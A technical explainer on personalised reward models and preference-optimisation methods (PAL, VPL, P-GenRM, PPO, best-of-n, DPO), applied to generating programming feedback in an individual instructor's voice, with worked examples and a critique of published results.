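A network f maps messages and ideal points into a space where distance reflects how different they seem to people, and the model predicts that the grader will prefer the message closer to her ideal point. In another version, each prototype is a function that takes the prompt and returns a direction, so the same person can want different things for different prompts. The score depends on how closely the message aligns with her weighted mixture of these directions. In both versions, training fits the network, the prototypes and everyone's weights together, and adding a new person only requires fitting K weights for her.

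Scoring messages by their distance from an ideal point allows a message to score lower for having too much of a good quality. If messages differed only in how many encouraging sentences they had, and the grader's ideal were one, V would beat both P and E. But her choice of V over P would fit any ideal above 0.5, and an ideal above two would put E ahead of V. The formula can therefore give the right answer but doesn't guarantee it, and the prototypes in the pool limit how far out her ideal can be.

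Chen's group tested PAL on choices between summaries, using a version of the data in which most people always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. An unpersonalised model correctly predicted new people's choices 55.4% of the time. PAL reached 91.6% after ten comparisons from each new person. Another personalised method scored 91% on the people in its training data but only 55% on new people.

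PAL achieved its striking result on a task that was easy to personalise and had fewer dimensions than an instructor's voice. There were only two kinds of people and two prototypes, so the model had to learn just one number about each newcomer, and even a couple of choices would show whether she liked long summaries.

### A vector inferred from the grader's choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, also represents each person with a short list of numbers. It computes the list from a handful of the person's comparisons using a second network, the *encoder*, instead of fitting the list by separate training. The reward model takes the list as input along with the prompt and the response.

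Because a few choices can't identify anyone's taste exactly, the encoder outputs a range of plausible lists, described by an average and a spread for each number. During training, developers draw a list at random from this range, and the reward model uses it to predict the person's choices. The log loss is lower when the list predicts those choices well. A second term in the loss pulls each person's range towards a common starting distribution, so the range moves away from that distribution only as far as her choices justify. Developers train the encoder and the reward model together on the pooled comparisons.

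The encoder needs no further training for a new grader. It takes her choices and returns a range, which should narrow as she makes more. Developers can also use the range to choose what to ask her next, by looking for the pair whose outcome would narrow it most. The drawback is that the encoder has to learn from the pool how to turn choices into a range, whereas logistic regression fits weights the same way for any set of choices.

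Barreto and colleagues compared their method with VPL by repeating VPL's published test as closely as they could. Their method scored 61.6%, about the same as VPL's 61.5%. Both figures are for people who were already in the training data, so they don't show which method is better for new people.

### A written summary of the grader

A list of numbers is hard for an instructor to check. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the numbers with text. In its method, PLUS, a language model reads a person's past conversations and choices and summarises what she likes. The reward model reads this summary with each response and scores the response.

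The summariser learns by reinforcement learning, without being told what a good summary looks like. Its reward depends on how well the reward model, given the summary, predicts the person's choices. The reward model trains at the same time, so it learns to use summaries as the summariser learns to write useful ones.

For the grader of V and P, a useful summary might be "Opens with one sentence of encouragement, states the mistake, gives the fix and names two or three cases to rerun." She could check whether "one sentence" is right and correct it if not. The word "one" would also count against E, which no amount of praise in the training pairs could do alone. But the summariser might equally write "likes encouragement and thorough testing", which fits the same choices and favours E.

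Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved reward model accuracy by 11% to 77% over a standard Bradley–Terry model, depending on the data. The 77% must be a relative gain, because a model that guesses already gets half of the pairs right. With new people and new topics, PLUS was 25% better than the best earlier personalised method they tried. The summaries also worked outside the system. With a summary, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote responses that won 72% of comparisons against its default responses.

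### Judges that write their own criteria

The last group of designs uses a *generative* reward model, a language model that writes out an evaluation before it gives a score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, start from the observation that one person can want different things in different situations. Their model therefore works out the criteria afresh for each prompt:

1. It reads the new prompt, a few of the person's earlier choices and any preferences that she has stated.
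2. It writes a short description of the person as she is likely to be in this situation.
3. It turns the description into criteria with weights, such as 30 points for helpfulness and 20 for accuracy.
4. It marks each candidate response against the criteria and adds up the marks.

An instructor may well grade a first assignment more gently than a final project, and this design can represent that difference without a separate reward model for each.

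Zhang's team, at Alibaba, trained the model in three stages. It first learned to imitate a stronger model's evaluations, which the researchers had filtered. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for picking the response the person preferred and a smaller one for covering her stated preferences. The third stage repeated the reinforcement learning with harder pairs. To reduce noise, the finished model can write several evaluations of the same response and average the scores. It can also add scores from the viewpoint of similar people, who are identified by sorting everyone into 50 groups.

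*P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) trains a language model to write a checklist for each person and prompt, which then guides the reward model. Each item's weight depends on how well it separates the responses the person preferred from those she rejected. For pairs like V and P, "contains encouragement" would get a high weight, but "names the right error" might get almost none, even if the grader cares a lot about the diagnosis, because both messages name the error.

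A related method, *PersRM-R1* (2025), has the reward model reason from one or a few samples of a person's own writing instead of her choices. Most instructors have plenty of old comments, so this would save the grader a lot of work. Like imitation, though, the method has no record of what she would have rejected.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of earlier choices that P-GenRM received from each person. Accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They argue that a model needs at least three choices to tell a pattern from a coincidence. The eight-point jump at the third choice, with no gain at the fourth, is odd, but the standard errors are around two points, so the exact shape of the curve may not mean much. Three choices are also very few for learning someone's teaching voice, because the model has to separate several habits.

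### Do personalised models beat a pooled one?

Each of these methods did well in tests designed by its own developers, but the results differ when one group tests several methods on the same data. Zhang's team used choices from two sources: Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. An earlier project had filtered both sources to keep people and prompts for which personal taste should matter. The reward models here are all built on the same language model, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the response that the person chose higher.

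| Reward model | Chatbot Arena (131 people) | PRISM (720 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry, not personalised | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| SynthesizeMe, with a written persona | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaging 16 evaluations and 8 from similar people | 75.9 | 68.1 |

VPL and PAL scored five to ten points lower than the plain model on both datasets. SynthesizeMe, an earlier method that writes a persona for each person, scored higher than the plain model on one dataset and slightly lower on the other. Only P-GenRM, which Zhang's team developed, scored higher on both. Rezk and colleagues likewise found that personalised reward models can perform worse than a global one.

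The extent to which people disagree can explain both PAL's 36-point lead in its own test and its ten-point deficit here. In the summarisation test, people wanted opposite things, so pooling their choices was useless. Chatbot users largely agree about what makes a good answer, as the InstructGPT contractors did, so a pooled model can learn their shared taste from everyone's choices at once. With such users, the data lost by splitting them up outweighs the benefit. A department whose instructors write in much the same way could therefore do well with a pooled model. The case for personalising is strongest for an instructor whose comments students recognise without a name on them.

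### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers where general quality should be of little help in choosing between them. It has 2,830 questions that people posted to online forums about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. For each question, the source data lists what that person wanted the answer to cover, based on their own longer explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one answer that covered these points and another that deliberately avoided them. The reward model has to pick the answer that covers them.

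Human annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the personal points, the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers were also a little worse on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, scoring between 4.3 and 4.7, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones.

Most of the reward models received only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person. The best of them, again Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72% to 76% depending on the topic. When it also received the list of personal points, it scored 98% to 99%. Ma and colleagues attribute the first result to the overlap between what one person wants and what most people want, and the gap of more than 20 points to what is personal. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, it may have had some advantage over the others.

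The models designed for personalisation did worse. Without a written description of the person (a persona), VPL scored 58% to 67% and PAL scored 49% to 51%, about what guessing would give. A plain Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data scored 58% to 61%. Adding the persona raised PAL to between 52% and 57%, and VPL to between 63% and 71%. With a smaller underlying language model, however, plain Bradley–Terry scored 69% to 71% without the persona, so the choice of language model mattered more than the method of personalising.

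This test is hard for VPL and PAL, and not entirely fair to them. Both methods learn about a person from her choices, but the benchmark has only one question per person and no earlier choices. Ma's group had to adapt the methods to work from a description, and trained them on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The low scores show that the methods don't transfer well to new people and new material without comparisons, but we can't tell from them how well VPL or PAL would do with thirty comparisons from an instructor.

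The reward models were less accurate when given a person's past posts in raw form than when given no personal information. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of what the person was likely to want, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level reached without personal information. This may be the most useful finding for a grader, and it favours the designs that put a person's taste into words before scoring.

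However, Personalized RewardBench tests what a person wants an answer to contain, which is not the kind of preference at issue here. Its developers took care to rule out style as a clue. Simple classifiers given only stylistic features, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words, picked the right answer at most 65% of the time, and rewording all the answers hardly changed the reward models' accuracy. An instructor's voice consists largely of the features these checks were meant to exclude, so a reward model could do well on the benchmark and still be unable to tell her comments from a colleague's.

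Ma's group also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and then to train that model by reinforcement learning. The ranking by accuracy matched the quality of the results better than rankings from two earlier benchmarks did, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, where 1 is a perfect match. The least accurate reward model, at about 54% on average, produced the second-best results in both tests. Six models are too few to say much about the correlation, but developers can't choose a reward model for a grader on accuracy alone.

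### When the grader resembles nobody in the pool

Borrowing works to the extent that someone in the pool has cared about the same things as the grader. Suppose she ends every comment with a question, so that the student has to find the last step alone, and no one else in the pool cares how comments end. Two messages are identical except that one ends with a question and the other with a statement. The shared features were trained on choices that didn't depend on this difference, so they may be the same for both messages. If so, the weighted sum gives both messages the same score whatever her weights are, and the model predicts that she will choose the question half of the time, however many such comparisons she makes.

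*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) makes the same point about robots that learn what a person wants. The choice of features limits which reward functions the robot can learn. In practice, other features usually capture part of a missing one. For example, questions tend to come with hedging and politeness. If the pool produced a feature for politeness but none for questions, fitting the grader's weights will attribute some of her liking for questions to politeness. The reward model will then predict her choices a little better than chance, but for the wrong reason. A policy trained against it would become more polite and might never ask a question.

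The other designs fail differently. PAL can only represent a grader as a mixture of its prototypes. If every prototype favours feedback with at least one encouraging sentence, a grader who wants none gets the nearest available mixture, and her feedback will contain praise she dislikes. VPL's encoder was not trained on choices like hers, and the pull towards the common distribution makes it likely to represent her as close to average.

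P-GenRM's results give some idea of how much a person's own choices matter. The people tested were ones the system could reasonably match with others. When it scored responses only from the viewpoint of eight similar people, its accuracy dropped from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM, below the plain pooled model on both. Adding 8 similar people to 16 evaluations of the person's own taste helped, but adding 16 made the results worse than adding none.

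Written summaries and criteria depend less on the pool, because they can describe a habit that nobody else has, such as "always ends with a question". The judge still has to infer the habit from a few choices and apply it as the grader would, and its general idea of good feedback can interfere with both. For example, a judge that has learned to favour clear answers may mark down a comment that deliberately withholds one.

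Developers can check for missing features by holding out some of the grader's comparisons and tracking accuracy on them as they fit her weights to more of the rest. If accuracy is still rising at thirty comparisons, she should make more. If it has levelled off at 65% but she usually makes the same choice when shown a pair again, the features probably omit something she cares about. Asking her to explain a few of the wrongly predicted choices may reveal what it is.

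Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a missing habit is fairly easy to add when someone can name it. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add features by hand, so a program that checks whether the last sentence is a question could supply one, with only one extra weight to fit. If nobody can put the habit into words, the network has to learn new features from her choices alone, which again takes far more comparisons than she is likely to make.

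## Optimising the language model against the score

Once a reward model can score messages, developers must decide how much training on its scores may change the policy's outputs.

### The objective and its solution

The usual objective is a trade-off. For one student's program, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes message y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy writes it. The policy should maximise

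J(π) = average of r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over the messages the policy writes. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the same messages. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on messages that the reference policy rarely writes. The number β sets the price of moving away. If β were zero, the best policy would write the top-scoring message every time, so the penalty preserves some variety as well as being a safeguard against errors in the score.

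Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the solution in a few lines, following earlier work. Both terms are averages over the policy's messages, so they combine into one:

J(π) = average of [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the bracket is the same as

−β ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 over all messages. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

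π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting it in leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is at best zero, and only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each message's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference policy writes only P, V or E about the invented program, and the reward model is the one from the previous section that gives 1.10 points (ln 3) for each encouraging sentence.

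| Message | Reward | Reference share | Multiplier, β = 1 | Share, β = 1 | Multiplier, β = 0.5 | Share, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.05 |
| V | ln 3 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.57 | 9 | 0.31 |
| E | 3 ln 3 | 0.01 | 27 | 0.13 | 729 | 0.64 |

With β at 1, the products are 0.60, 1.17 and 0.27, which add up to 2.04. Dividing each product by that total gives the shares. With β at 0.5, the total is 11.40. As β falls, V first gains share from P and then loses share to E, which overtakes V once β is below about 0.60. The grader has not yet seen an example of E, and whether the shift towards it is good or bad depends on what she thinks of it.

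The solution depends only on the ratio r/β, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every score. The same β therefore restrains the policy less when the grader is more careful. A message that the reference policy would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

This calculation takes a minute on paper with three messages, but nobody can compute Z for real ones, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token messages. The methods below try to approximate π* without computing Z.

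### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a trial-and-error training method, for robots and video games. The policy writes messages about a batch of programs, and the reward model scores each message. Developers subtract β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) from each score to build the KL penalty into the reward. PPO then calculates each message's *advantage*, which is its penalised score minus the score expected from the policy for that program. Updates make messages with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

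At the start of the example, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so there is no penalty and the average score is 0.46. P's advantage is −0.46, V's is 0.64 and E's is 2.83. E's is by far the largest, but the policy writes E only once in a hundred messages, so the early updates mostly shift probability from P to V. As E becomes more common, its penalty grows. When E's share reaches 0.13, about 13 times its reference share, the penalty at β = 1 is 2.58 and E's penalised score has dropped from 3.30 to 0.71. P and V are also at 0.71 by then, so no message has an advantage over another and the policy stops changing, with the shares shown in the table.

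A message is a long series of token choices, so PPO has to estimate how much each token contributed to the final score. It usually does this by training another network, the *value function*, to predict that score from the text so far. If the prediction rises after "Searching for 1 and n separately was a good plan", the tokens in that sentence get a positive advantage.

Writing and scoring messages is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. But the policy wrote the batch before those updates, so the batch becomes a worse guide as the policy changes. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With *clipping* at a limit of 0.2, pushing the ratio above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage, doesn't improve the objective further. If each message were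 a single token, V could go from 0.39 to about 0.47 in one round, and E would need about fifteen rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.13.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39, worse than a random policy, with no limit on its updates. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, while the KL penalty limits how far it ends up from the reference policy. Clipping approximates what *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) calls a trust region, using little compute. Without the penalty, a long run can still take the policy far from the reference in small steps.

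PPO is complex because developers typically run the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function together during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) count repeated sampling and dependence on a good reward model among PPO's main drawbacks.

### Best-of-n

For each student, best-of-n samples n drafts from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy.

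In the example, the result is E if at least one draft is E, and P only if every draft is P. With four drafts, the student gets P 13% of the time, V 83% and E 4%. With a hundred drafts, P practically disappears, V falls to 37% and E rises to 63%. So a larger n acts much like a smaller β, but not exactly. At β = 0.5, E has a similar share to the one it has with a hundred drafts, but P still has 5%.

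The mismatch arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If E scored 1.2 instead of 3.3, best-of-n would produce the same shares, but the KL solution would give E far less weight. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), best-of-n multiplies a message's reference probability by nFⁿ⁻¹, where F is the share of the reference policy's messages that score no higher. This formula assumes that ties are rare. The multiplier cannot exceed n, so four drafts can make E at most four times as common.

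The distance that best-of-n moves from the reference policy also has a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for four drafts and 3.62 for a hundred. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds that the true distance levels off when there are few possible messages. If the only possible messages are P, V and E, the exact figure for a hundred drafts is 2.61. Real policies can word a comment in very many ways, so the formula should be more accurate for them when n is moderate.

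Best-of-n can look closer to optimal when judged by how often the chosen draft wins than by its average score, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the chosen draft outscores a single ordinary draft with probability n/(n + 1), or 80% for four drafts, which is within one percentage point of the best possible for the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) measures the average score and finds that best-of-n can fall well short of the best trade-off, in one example until n reaches about 50. It proposes drawing n drafts and then picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As n grows, the result approaches the KL solution with β equal to λ.

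### Reward-guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding adjusts the policy's next-token probabilities during generation to favour tokens that should lead to a higher score. In a version that Maxim Khanov and colleagues published in 2024, the reward model scores the unfinished text with each of the most likely next tokens added in turn. The program then adds a multiple of that score to the language model's own score for the token.

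Doing this exactly would give the KL solution. P begins with "Your", V with "Searching" and E with "What", so at β = 1 we would only need to change the probabilities of those three opening words from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.29, 0.57 and 0.13. But this requires knowing, after only the word "What", that the finished message will score 3.30. The grader has compared only complete messages, and a reward model trained on her choices may score a fragment inaccurately. Sidharth Mudgal and colleagues (2023) therefore train a separate scorer to predict the final reward from an unfinished text. This scorer does the same job as PPO's value function, but the method leaves the policy unchanged.

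### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Woodrow's team used for the probability course, skips the reward model. It starts from the KL solution and turns the formula round, so that the reward depends on the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two messages about the same program. Both have the same Z, so it cancels:

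r(V) − r(P) = β ln(π*(V) / π_ref(V)) − β ln(π*(P) / π_ref(P)).

Putting this gap into the log loss from the previous section gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

−ln σ(β ln(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β ln(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself to predict the grader's choices. In place of a reward model's score, it uses β times the log of a message's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy.

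The earlier figures confirm that DPO reaches the same solution. At β = 1, the solution made V 1.47 times as likely as before and P 0.49 times as likely. The first factor is three times the second, so the predicted probability that the grader picks V is 75%, which matches how often she picks it. Training stabilises there because DPO weights each pair by how wrong the policy's prediction was. V wins three times as often as P, but each V win has a weight of 0.25 and each P win has a weight of 0.75, so their effects cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

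These pairs determine only the ratio of V to P, which is 1.95 to 1. E appears in none of them, so its share depends on how the network generalises. DPO has no reward model to assign E a score of 3.30, but it can still over-optimise.

In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On a task where the researchers knew the true reward, DPO also achieved more reward for the same KL divergence than a version of PPO trained on the true reward. That version didn't rely on a learned reward model, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. However, DPO's own developers ran these experiments, and PPO is sensitive to its settings.

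Liu, Shi and Sun's survey concludes that neither a separate reward model nor DPO is always better. A separate reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce, as a single grader's always are, or when the assumptions about preferences are wrong. DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the preferences well.

### A separate model for every grader

Suppose a department has twenty instructors who each want feedback in their own voice. Their personalised reward model shares its features across instructors and gives each instructor 32 weights.

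| Method | Trained for each grader | Work for each student | When the grader's taste changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward weights, then a policy | One message | Refit the weights and retrain the policy |
| Best-of-n | Reward weights | n drafts, n scores | Refit the weights |
| Reward-guided decoding | Reward weights, and perhaps a scorer for unfinished text | One message, with several scores per token | Refit the weights, and perhaps the scorer |
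| DPO | A policy | One message | Retrain the policy |

Developers can create twenty policies without storing twenty full language models. They can freeze the main model and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each instructor. Ranjan and colleagues did this for one professor, using an adapter with about ten million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that adapter takes up 20 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters. Storage is therefore a minor problem, but PPO still requires a training run for every instructor, and someone has to check that each run went well.

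DPO is simpler to run, but in its plain form it gives up the main benefit of the personalised reward model. Developers have to use the grader's few hundred comparisons to adjust ten million adapter parameters instead of 32 weights, and other instructors' choices help only if developers first train a shared policy on them. DPO also learns only from programs on which she has compared messages, while PPO can use every program in the archive because the reward model scores the messages.

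Best-of-n and reward-guided decoding let all twenty instructors share one policy. Rafailov and colleagues consider best-of-n impractical even for moderate n, because every request needs n responses. That is a serious objection for a public chatbot, but 16 drafts for each of 200 students comes to only 3,200 short messages per assignment, which a computer can write overnight. A more serious limit is that best-of-n can pick only from what the shared policy writes. If one draft in a thousand sounds like the grader, a set of 16 has less than a 2% chance of including one that does. Fine-tuning on her old comments would help, but she would then need her own adapter.

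Best-of-n on a shared policy looks like the sensible first choice for a department starting out. It needs no extra training run, and an instructor who dislikes the results can make a few more comparisons and see the effect the same day. Training a policy makes more sense once an instructor's weights have stopped changing, or if the shared policy can't write in her voice.

### Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly

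Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading for methods such as PPO. Suppose a reward model that scores from −1 to 1 gives nonsense −1, P 0.80 and V 0.82. It ranks every pair correctly, but if a policy already writes sensible comments, its drafts all get almost the same score. The advantages are then close to zero, so each update barely changes the policy.

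The *reward variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over messages that the current policy is likely to write. Razin's group prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward. Multiplying all the scores by ten would increase the variance but also weaken the KL penalty, so reward models must be on a common scale to be compared fairly.

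For a simplified kind of policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible message, they also prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training against an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good message much higher than all the others. Nobody would choose such an inaccurate reward model, but this extreme case shows that accuracy can't guarantee fast training.

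In experiments closer to practice, the researchers used an existing reward model in place of human judges and trained five others to imitate it. The five differed in what share of their training pairs came from the policy's own drafts rather than a public dataset. The researchers also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the original model's scores together without changing their order. After normalisation, its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imitations. The imitations ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own drafts correctly, but training against them improved the true reward much faster than training against the perfectly accurate model.

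After one pass through the training programs, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own drafts. The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, because there were only a few reward models and one was built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward but no matching rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

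Variance also depends on where the comparisons come from. Of the five reward models, the one trained entirely on the policy's own drafts had the highest variance and the best accuracy on those drafts, but the worst accuracy on the public dataset. That is a reason to have the grader compare two drafts from the policy she will use. A reward model that has only learned to detect authorship may give all those drafts nearly the same low score. Low variance doesn't hurt best-of-n, since a gap of 0.02 is enough to pick V over P. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for that method.

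Because variance also depends on the policy, a reward model that works well with one language model can train another slowly. Similarly, one instructor could get a good result much sooner than another, even if their reward models are equally accurate and they start from the same policy, because the policy's usual drafts already differ in ways she cares about.

### When some users' rewards are harder to optimise

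Kim and Choi (2026) found differences of this kind between users in *To Go Far, Go Together*, which studied simulated robots rather than text. The users were scripts written to favour a particular way of moving, for example at a certain speed. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each user until it predicted at least 90% of that user's choices on held-out pairs. They then used PPO to train a policy for each user from the same random starting point.

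Users who wanted slow movement generally got it, but satisfaction fell as the preferred speed rose. For a running robot with a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the researchers increased training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. A bonus for trying unfamiliar movements helped some users but didn't close the gap between users. A plausible explanation is that a robot that can barely walk never produces the fast movements that would earn a clearly higher score.

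CurriPO starts with the easier users and builds on their policies to serve the harder ones. It trains a policy for one user, saves it, and tests all the saved policies against every user's reward model. It then picks a user who is still poorly served but within reach, and continues training from the saved policy that suits that user best. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their reward model scores highest. For the running robot, with 100 users who preferred different speeds, average satisfaction was 0.51, compared with 0.35 for separate PPO runs. Training took 1.6 hours instead of 22, mainly because many users could share a policy.

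When the researchers shuffled the order of training, satisfaction dropped sharply for the users who were hardest to serve. Removing the KL penalty, which in CurriPO measures distance from the saved policy that each stage starts from, also lowered satisfaction in most settings.

Language models may show smaller differences, because a fine-tuned language model already writes passable feedback, while a robot policy with random weights can do almost nothing. Real instructors' preferences are also less clear-cut than those of scripts with a target speed. But an instructor whose comments are unlike anything the policy writes would have much the same problem as the users who wanted speed. Training for her could start from the policy of a colleague who writes in a similar style, or from one fine-tuned on her own old comments.

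## What the experiments with instructors found

Ranjan and colleagues trained their system, PERSA, on one professor's comments, using imitation, then a reward model, then PPO. It is probably the closest published experiment to the single-grader case, and its reported scores are nearly perfect. Woodrow and colleagues trained a model on the choices of a whole teaching team. Their results are more modest but easier to trust, because members of the course staff judged the comments blind.

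### Two hundred comments by one professor

The PERSA data consist mainly of 200 programs, each either correct or containing a deliberate error, with the professor's comment on each. The researchers trained on 70% of them, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, or about 40 programs. They removed near-duplicates first and made sure no program appeared in both the training and test sets.

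Ranjan and colleagues also used two public datasets, but neither can be used to test whether a model matches this professor's voice. In one, other experts explain syntax errors in 240 programs. The other has 900 code reviews, and the model's task is to write the revised code, so it is unclear what a score for professor-like style would mean. It is also unclear whether one professor wrote all 200 comments, because Ranjan and colleagues describe them as the work of the course's instructor but elsewhere refer to "a small number of instructors".

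The team used two small language models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Earlier research had suggested that a model's style depends mostly on its last layers, which are closest to the choice of the next word. The team therefore froze the models and trained adapters only in the last four layers, hoping to change the style without making the models less accurate about code.

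To measure style, they trained a classifier to tell the professor's comments from other feedback. A message's style score is the classifier's estimate, as a percentage, of the probability that the professor wrote it. In tests that left out parts of the method, the untrained Llama model scored 14.0. Imitation alone raised that to 82.0, PPO alone to 60.0, and imitation followed by PPO to 96.2, so imitation by itself accounts for 68 of the 82 points gained. The low score for PPO alone makes sense, because PPO can only reinforce messages that the policy already writes, and an untrained model seldom writes like the professor.

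The position of the adapters mattered much less. Training every parameter gave a style score of 92.0, adapters in all layers gave 96.0, and adapters in only the top two layers gave 94.0. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the capacity for style is concentrated in the late layers. PERSA's lead of 0.2 points over adapters in all layers is far too small to establish that, but the results suggest that training a small part of the model is enough.

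The team also tried three methods that need no separate reward model: DPO, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary imitation, so a single training run combines imitation and preference learning. KTO uses a loss inspired by prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. The table compares them on the professor's programs. BLEU measures how closely a message's wording matches the professor's own comment on the same program, and the win rate is the percentage of programs on which a method's message beats the untrained model's.

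| Training | Style, Llama | BLEU, Llama | Win rate, Llama | Style, Gemma | Win rate, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 6.4 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Imitation (SFT) | 82.0 | 80.0 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Standard RLHF, all parameters | 84.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 95.0 |
| DPO | 94.0 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 94.0 |
| KTO | 95.0 | 94.6 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| ORPO | 95.6 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
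| PERSA | 96.2 | 95.8 | 90.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

On Llama, PERSA leads ORPO by 0.6 points on style and trails it by 0.1 on win rate. With about 40 test programs and one message for each, a single program moves the win rate by 2.5 points, so the two are effectively tied. On Gemma, PERSA clearly leads on style, but the win rates are the same. An instructor using the Llama model would apparently lose very little by choosing ORPO and skipping PPO.

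### What PERSA's scores measure

The reward model scored both messages, and the one with the higher score won. No people judged the messages, although Ranjan and colleagues at one point describe the win rate as alignment with human preference. PPO had trained PERSA's policy to raise that same score, so a high win rate shows that the training worked as designed but is weak evidence of what the professor would think.

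PPO raised the win rate only from 86% to 90%, and ORPO did equally well without using the reward model. A policy trained hard against a reward model should score higher on that model than other policies do. The narrow gap may mean that PPO changed the policy only a little, although a win rate doesn't measure how large each win is.

The style score comes from a different model, a classifier with a related weakness. If a language model wrote the "other feedback" in the classifier's training data, the score may partly reflect who wrote a comment. The researchers don't say how many comparisons trained the reward model or where the losing messages came from. They say they checked the classifier on held-out comments but give no accuracy figure.

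Every trained model in the table scored 100% for correctness, but the test was easy. The researchers extracted a verdict from each message on whether the program works, and compared it with the result of automated tests. In one example, a program searches a list before reading it in, and the untrained model gives vague advice about input handling and edge cases. That message could count as correct because it implies that something is wrong, and so could a message that suggests the wrong fix. The scores therefore don't measure whether PPO made the diagnoses better or worse.

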